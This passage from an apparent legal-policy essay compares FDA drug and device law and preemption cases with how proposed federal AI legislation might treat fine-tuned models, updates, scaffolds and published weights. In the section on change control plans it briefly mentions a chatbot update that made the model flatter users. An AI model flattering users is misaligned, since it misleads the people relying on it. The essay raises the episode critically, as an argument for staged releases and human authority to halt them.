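In *United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit compared the mixture with the whole tissue as it left the body, and ruled for the FDA. Two judges found the wording unclear but thought the structure of the rules resolved the question. The FDA regulates the riskiest tissue products fully, regulates others only to prevent infection, and exempts procedures that are no riskier than ordinary surgery, such as skin grafts. The doctors' reading would have exempted any amount of processing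 if they finished it the same day. The third judge, Michelle Friedland, thought both readings were reasonable and deferred to the agency. In a very similar case in 2021, the Eleventh Circuit had called the same rule unambiguous. The Supreme Court declined to hear the California doctors' appeal in October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025).

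A judge deciding whether a fine-tuned model is new would have to make the same kind of choice. A company that trains an adapter can argue, as the doctors did, that it has not altered the original material, but the model as a whole behaves differently. The Ninth Circuit's approach and GAAIA's definition of a model both favour comparing the whole model.

The doctors wanted a court to treat their processing as something states regulate, because that would free them from federal drug law. Under GAAIA, by contrast, a company would often want a court to find that it had made a new model, because states could not then specifically regulate the work. When the FDA won, the clinics came under federal rules on safety, manufacturing and labels. A company that won the equivalent argument about a small model would escape state rules without coming under comparable federal ones. The Ninth Circuit resolved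 its doubts in favour of more oversight for riskier processing, but a judge who borrowed only its method of comparison could end up with less oversight.

The FDA's idea of minimal manipulation may be more useful to legislators than the outcome of either case. Processing counts as minimal if it doesn't alter the characteristics that matter for that kind of tissue, however much processing there was. For fat, these are the ones that make it useful for repair or replacement. A similar rule for AI would have to name the characteristics that matter, such as a model's refusals. Companies would then have to test whether those had changed, because training on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

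### Approving a device's updates in advance

The stem cell rules classify a change after someone has made it. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress added this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, to device law in December 2022. It is relevant to chatbots and coding agents that companies update every few days or hours.

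The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can cover both automatic and manual software updates. The FDA's 2025 version recommends the same contents.

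For example, a company that sells software for examining skin lesions might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras. The plan would set the accuracy each new version must reach before release, and the company would measure it on images not used in training. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a "limited number" of specific changes, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*. This recommendation should make companies less likely to write the broad plans that the EU's rule on planned changes encourages.

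The law also limits how much unreviewed changes can influence later approvals. When a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older device with a plan, the FDA must compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under that plan. AI legislation could use a similar rule to stop a series of small updates from becoming the new baseline.

These plans suit a single-purpose device better than a general chatbot, because a manufacturer can say in advance what counts as a correct reading of a skin lesion. A plan built on OpenAI's standard tests would have let through the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A plan for a chatbot would also need a trial on a small share of users, a way to restore the old version, and someone with the authority to stop a release when testers say something feels wrong.

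It is less clear how a plan would affect a patient's right to sue. *Riegel* protects a design that the FDA has fully approved, so a manufacturer would argue that approval of the plan covers every version made under it. A patient could reply that the FDA had permitted the change but not required it. The patient would have a stronger case if the manufacturer had gone outside the plan, since that could support a parallel claim.

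### A hip made from parts with different approvals

Surgeons sometimes combine parts that the FDA reviewed separately, much as software companies combine a model with a scaffold and tools. Walter Shuker had a hip replaced in 2009 with parts made by Smith & Nephew. The FDA had cleared most of them, including the metal head and the stem, through its shorter review process. It had fully approved the metal liner, but only for a different hip system, as the liner's label stated. About 21 months after the surgery, Shuker developed increasing pain. His surgeon found metal debris in his body, and he needed several more operations.

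Shuker and his wife argued that the device was the whole hip, a combination the FDA had never approved. In *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew, PLC* (2018), the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide the point, and it examined each part separately. The statute's definition of a device includes "any component, part, or accessory". Federal law also lets doctors use parts in ways the FDA has not approved, and the FDA supported examining the parts separately. The court decided that the Shukers' main claims were about the liner, and that federal law barred those claims because the liner had full approval.

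The Shukers' lawyer had argued that the debris came from the parts rubbing together, so blaming only one of them would be irresponsible. Some trial judges had allowed claims like this because nobody at the FDA had reviewed the combination. The Third Circuit rejected the judges' approach, and for safety this is the weakest part of its decision. Two parts can be safe separately and dangerous together, and a court that examines them separately may find no fault in the part a patient can still sue over. The liner also kept its protection in a hip for which the FDA had never approved it.

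The court left patients some other claims. A state could require a warning on the cleared parts against using them with metal liners, because the FDA had set no specific labelling rules for those parts. The Shukers could also sue over Smith & Nephew's advertising. In February 2009 the company had announced the liner as an option for the kind of hip system Shuker received. Federal law already banned misleading advertising for the liner, so this claim added nothing to the company's federal duties.

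Under GAAIA, a judge following *Shuker* would ask which part of an AI product a state law regulated. A rule requiring a shopping agent to ask a person before paying concerns the scaffold, so it should survive, like the warning on the cleared parts. A rule about how developers train models to handle payments would be at risk, even if the model caused no trouble until someone added a payment tool.

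*Shuker* helps states when one company makes both the model and the scaffold. Smith & Nephew made every part of the hip, but the court still considered the parts separately, so a developer could not easily argue that its coding tool is part of developing the model inside it. Hip parts each have their own label and FDA file, though, so they would be easier to separate than a model and the scaffold its developer trained it in.

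### Who is responsible for a copy

Because a generic drug must carry the brand-name drug's label, some injured patients have sued the brand-name company that wrote the label, even though another company made the pills. Elizabeth Conte took generic metoclopramide for almost four years and developed the same movement disorder as the women in *Mensing*. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court let her sue Wyeth, which made the brand-name version. The court reasoned that Wyeth could foresee that doctors would rely on its information about the drug and that pharmacists would then supply a generic.

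California's supreme court adopted the same rule in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). In 2007 a pregnant woman took generic terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent early labour, and her twins later had developmental problems. The court held unanimously that a brand-name company owes a duty to people who take the generic, because the generic maker cannot strengthen the label on its own. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand-name drug in 2001, but the court held 4–3 that this did not automatically end Novartis's responsibility for warnings it should have added before the sale.

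Massachusetts took a middle position in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018). Brian Rafferty had sexual side effects from generic finasteride, a prostate drug, that continued after he stopped taking it. He said Merck, the brand-name maker, had already updated its warnings in some other countries. The state's highest court ruled that users of a generic could not sue the brand-name company for ordinary negligence but could sue for recklessness. A company is reckless if it intentionally leaves the label unchanged when it knows, or has reason to know, of an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury.

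Most states' courts have refused to hold brand-name drug companies liable for injuries from another company's generic. In *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), a federal appeals court applying Maryland law rejected a claim against a brand-name company after a baby died following treatment with another company's generic. These courts reason that a company should answer for what it sells. The brand-name company has already paid for the research and usually loses most of its sales once generics arrive, so liability would also make it pay for injuries from its competitors' drugs. Alabama's supreme court sided with California in allowing such claims in 2014, but the state's legislature reversed the rule the next year.

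The closest AI counterpart to a generic drug is an exact copy of a model with published weights. The company running the copy may know little about its dangers beyond what the developer wrote, and the developer published the weights expecting people to copy them. Under California's reasoning, someone injured by the copy might sue the developer over misleading documentation. But that reasoning rested partly on a generic maker's inability to change its label. Anyone who downloads weights can retrain the model, add filters or write new warnings, so the case for holding the developer liable is weaker.

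The Massachusetts rule may suit published weights better. Under it, a developer could be liable for saying nothing about a grave danger it had learned of in its model, but not for careless documentation alone. But the rule gives developers little reason to look for dangers they don't already know about.

Distillation is a more distant comparison because a student model differs from its teacher, no law requires the two to match, and the teacher's developer does not write the student's documentation. If the student's developer collected the training data through fake accounts, the teacher's developer never agreed to the copying. Even in California, a person injured by the student model would have little basis for suing the teacher's developer. GAAIA would let each state decide these questions, because it preserves common-law suits.

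### State bans on approved drugs

A state can also restrict how people use a product without changing the product itself. With AI, it could ban therapy by chatbot, or ban a particular model that state officials consider dangerous. Courts have reached different results on comparable limits for drugs.

In October 2013 the FDA approved Zohydro, a long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone, although the capsules had no feature to make them harder to crush and abuse. Massachusetts governor Deval Patrick declared a public health emergency the following March, and the state banned the drug. In *Zogenix v. Patrick* (2014), federal judge Rya Zobel blocked the ban. She reasoned that letting a state overrule the FDA's decision about a drug would obstruct the agency's work of making drugs available to the public.

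*GenBioPro v. Raynes* concerned a 2022 West Virginia law that bans most abortions, whatever method the doctor uses. GenBioPro makes generic mifepristone, an abortion drug. It is one of about 70 drugs with special federal safety conditions, according to Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Gets Go-Ahead to Regulate Abortion Pill's Use*. The conditions include that only certified clinicians may prescribe it and only certified clinicians and pharmacies may dispense it. The company argued that these conditions left states no power to restrict access, and that Congress had told the FDA to balance safety against access.

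In *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld the state's ban 2–1. The majority reasoned that the state law "regulates the incidence of abortion", a different field from the federal rules on the drug, in a passage quoted by the law blog Religion Clause (2025). It also described federal drug law as "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling", according to *GenBioPro v. Raynes*, a page by Alliance Defending Freedom, which helped represent the state.

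| State rule | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts bans Zohydro | Blocked | The state was overruling the FDA's decision on the drug |
| Massachusetts allows Zohydro only if other treatments "have failed" | Blocked | The FDA label required only that they be "inadequate" |
| Massachusetts changes the condition to match the label | Allowed | The state no longer demanded more than the label |
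| West Virginia bans most abortions, including those with mifepristone | Upheld | The state was regulating abortion by any method |
| West Virginia bans prescribing mifepristone by telemedicine | Trial court found it preempted; not part of the appeal | The rule dealt with how clinicians provide the drug, which the FDA also regulates |

The lawyer Boranian contrasts the West Virginia decision with the earlier orders protecting a pain medicine. The two results are easier to reconcile if a state's reason for restricting a drug matters. Massachusetts disagreed with the FDA about whether one drug was safe enough to sell, whereas West Virginia objected to abortion, and its law would apply equally to a perfectly safe drug. This also helps explain why West Virginia's narrower rule on telemedicine fared worse in court than its near-total ban.

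However, a test based on the state's reason is easy to exploit. A state that objects to a drug on safety grounds could ban the treatment the drug provides and call the ban a moral judgement. Greer Donley, a law professor who studies abortion, says the decision "theoretically provides support for banning other FDA-approved drugs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Abortion Drug Ruling Unlikely to End Debate on State Oversight* (2025). Other courts may prefer to confine the decision to abortion. The majority emphasised that the Supreme Court had returned abortion to the states only three years earlier, and wanted a clear instruction from Congress before taking the subject away from them again.

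A state ban on therapy by any chatbot resembles West Virginia's law, because it concerns a practice and applies to every model. A ban on one model that officials think is too dangerous is closer to the Massachusetts ban. Both would probably survive under GAAIA, since they concern use after deployment and no federal official would have approved the model. The ban on a single model would be more likely to be struck down under the FRONTIER Act if the Secretary of Commerce had suspended that model, examined it and then formally allowed it back on the market. The developer could then argue, as Zohydro's maker did, that the state was overruling a federal decision about its product.

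### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The drug and device cases depend heavily on federal approval, which neither AI bill would require. *Shuker* applied the liner's approval even though the liner was used in a hip system it was not approved for, and *Zogenix* protected the FDA's approval of one drug. Without a federal approval, these cases can help a judge decide what a state law regulates, but they provide much weaker grounds for setting it aside. The stem cell cases apply better to AI because nobody had approved anything and the judges had to classify the work itself.

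Under *Riegel*, a jury verdict on design counts as a state requirement like any other. GAAIA would displace state statutes that specifically regulate training but leave injury suits alone, so developers would learn some of their duties from verdicts, after the injuries had happened. *Riegel* and *Shuker* are therefore poor guides to which injury suits GAAIA would allow, and a developer trying to block one would probably have to rely on implied preemption.

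The third difference is that a company can change software after selling it. Shuker needed an operation to remove his liner, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the filters or restore an older version within a day or so. Such a developer could rarely argue, as the generic drug makers did, that it had no lawful way to act. It is closer to Wyeth in *Levine*, which remained responsible for its warning as long as it sold the drug. Published weights are more like an implant, because the developer can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one but cannot remove the copies people already have.

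Frequent changes also make an injury harder to prove. Phenergan's active ingredient stayed the same for decades, so old reports of gangrene were still useful evidence in *Levine*. A chatbot that harms someone may have new weights within days, and tests of the new version may show nothing wrong. The injured person would need the old weights, the instructions and filters that ran with them, and a record of the conversation, most of which only the company has. A state could require companies to keep these for every version they offer to the public. That rule would have a good chance of surviving under GAAIA, because a company could comply without changing how it trains its models.
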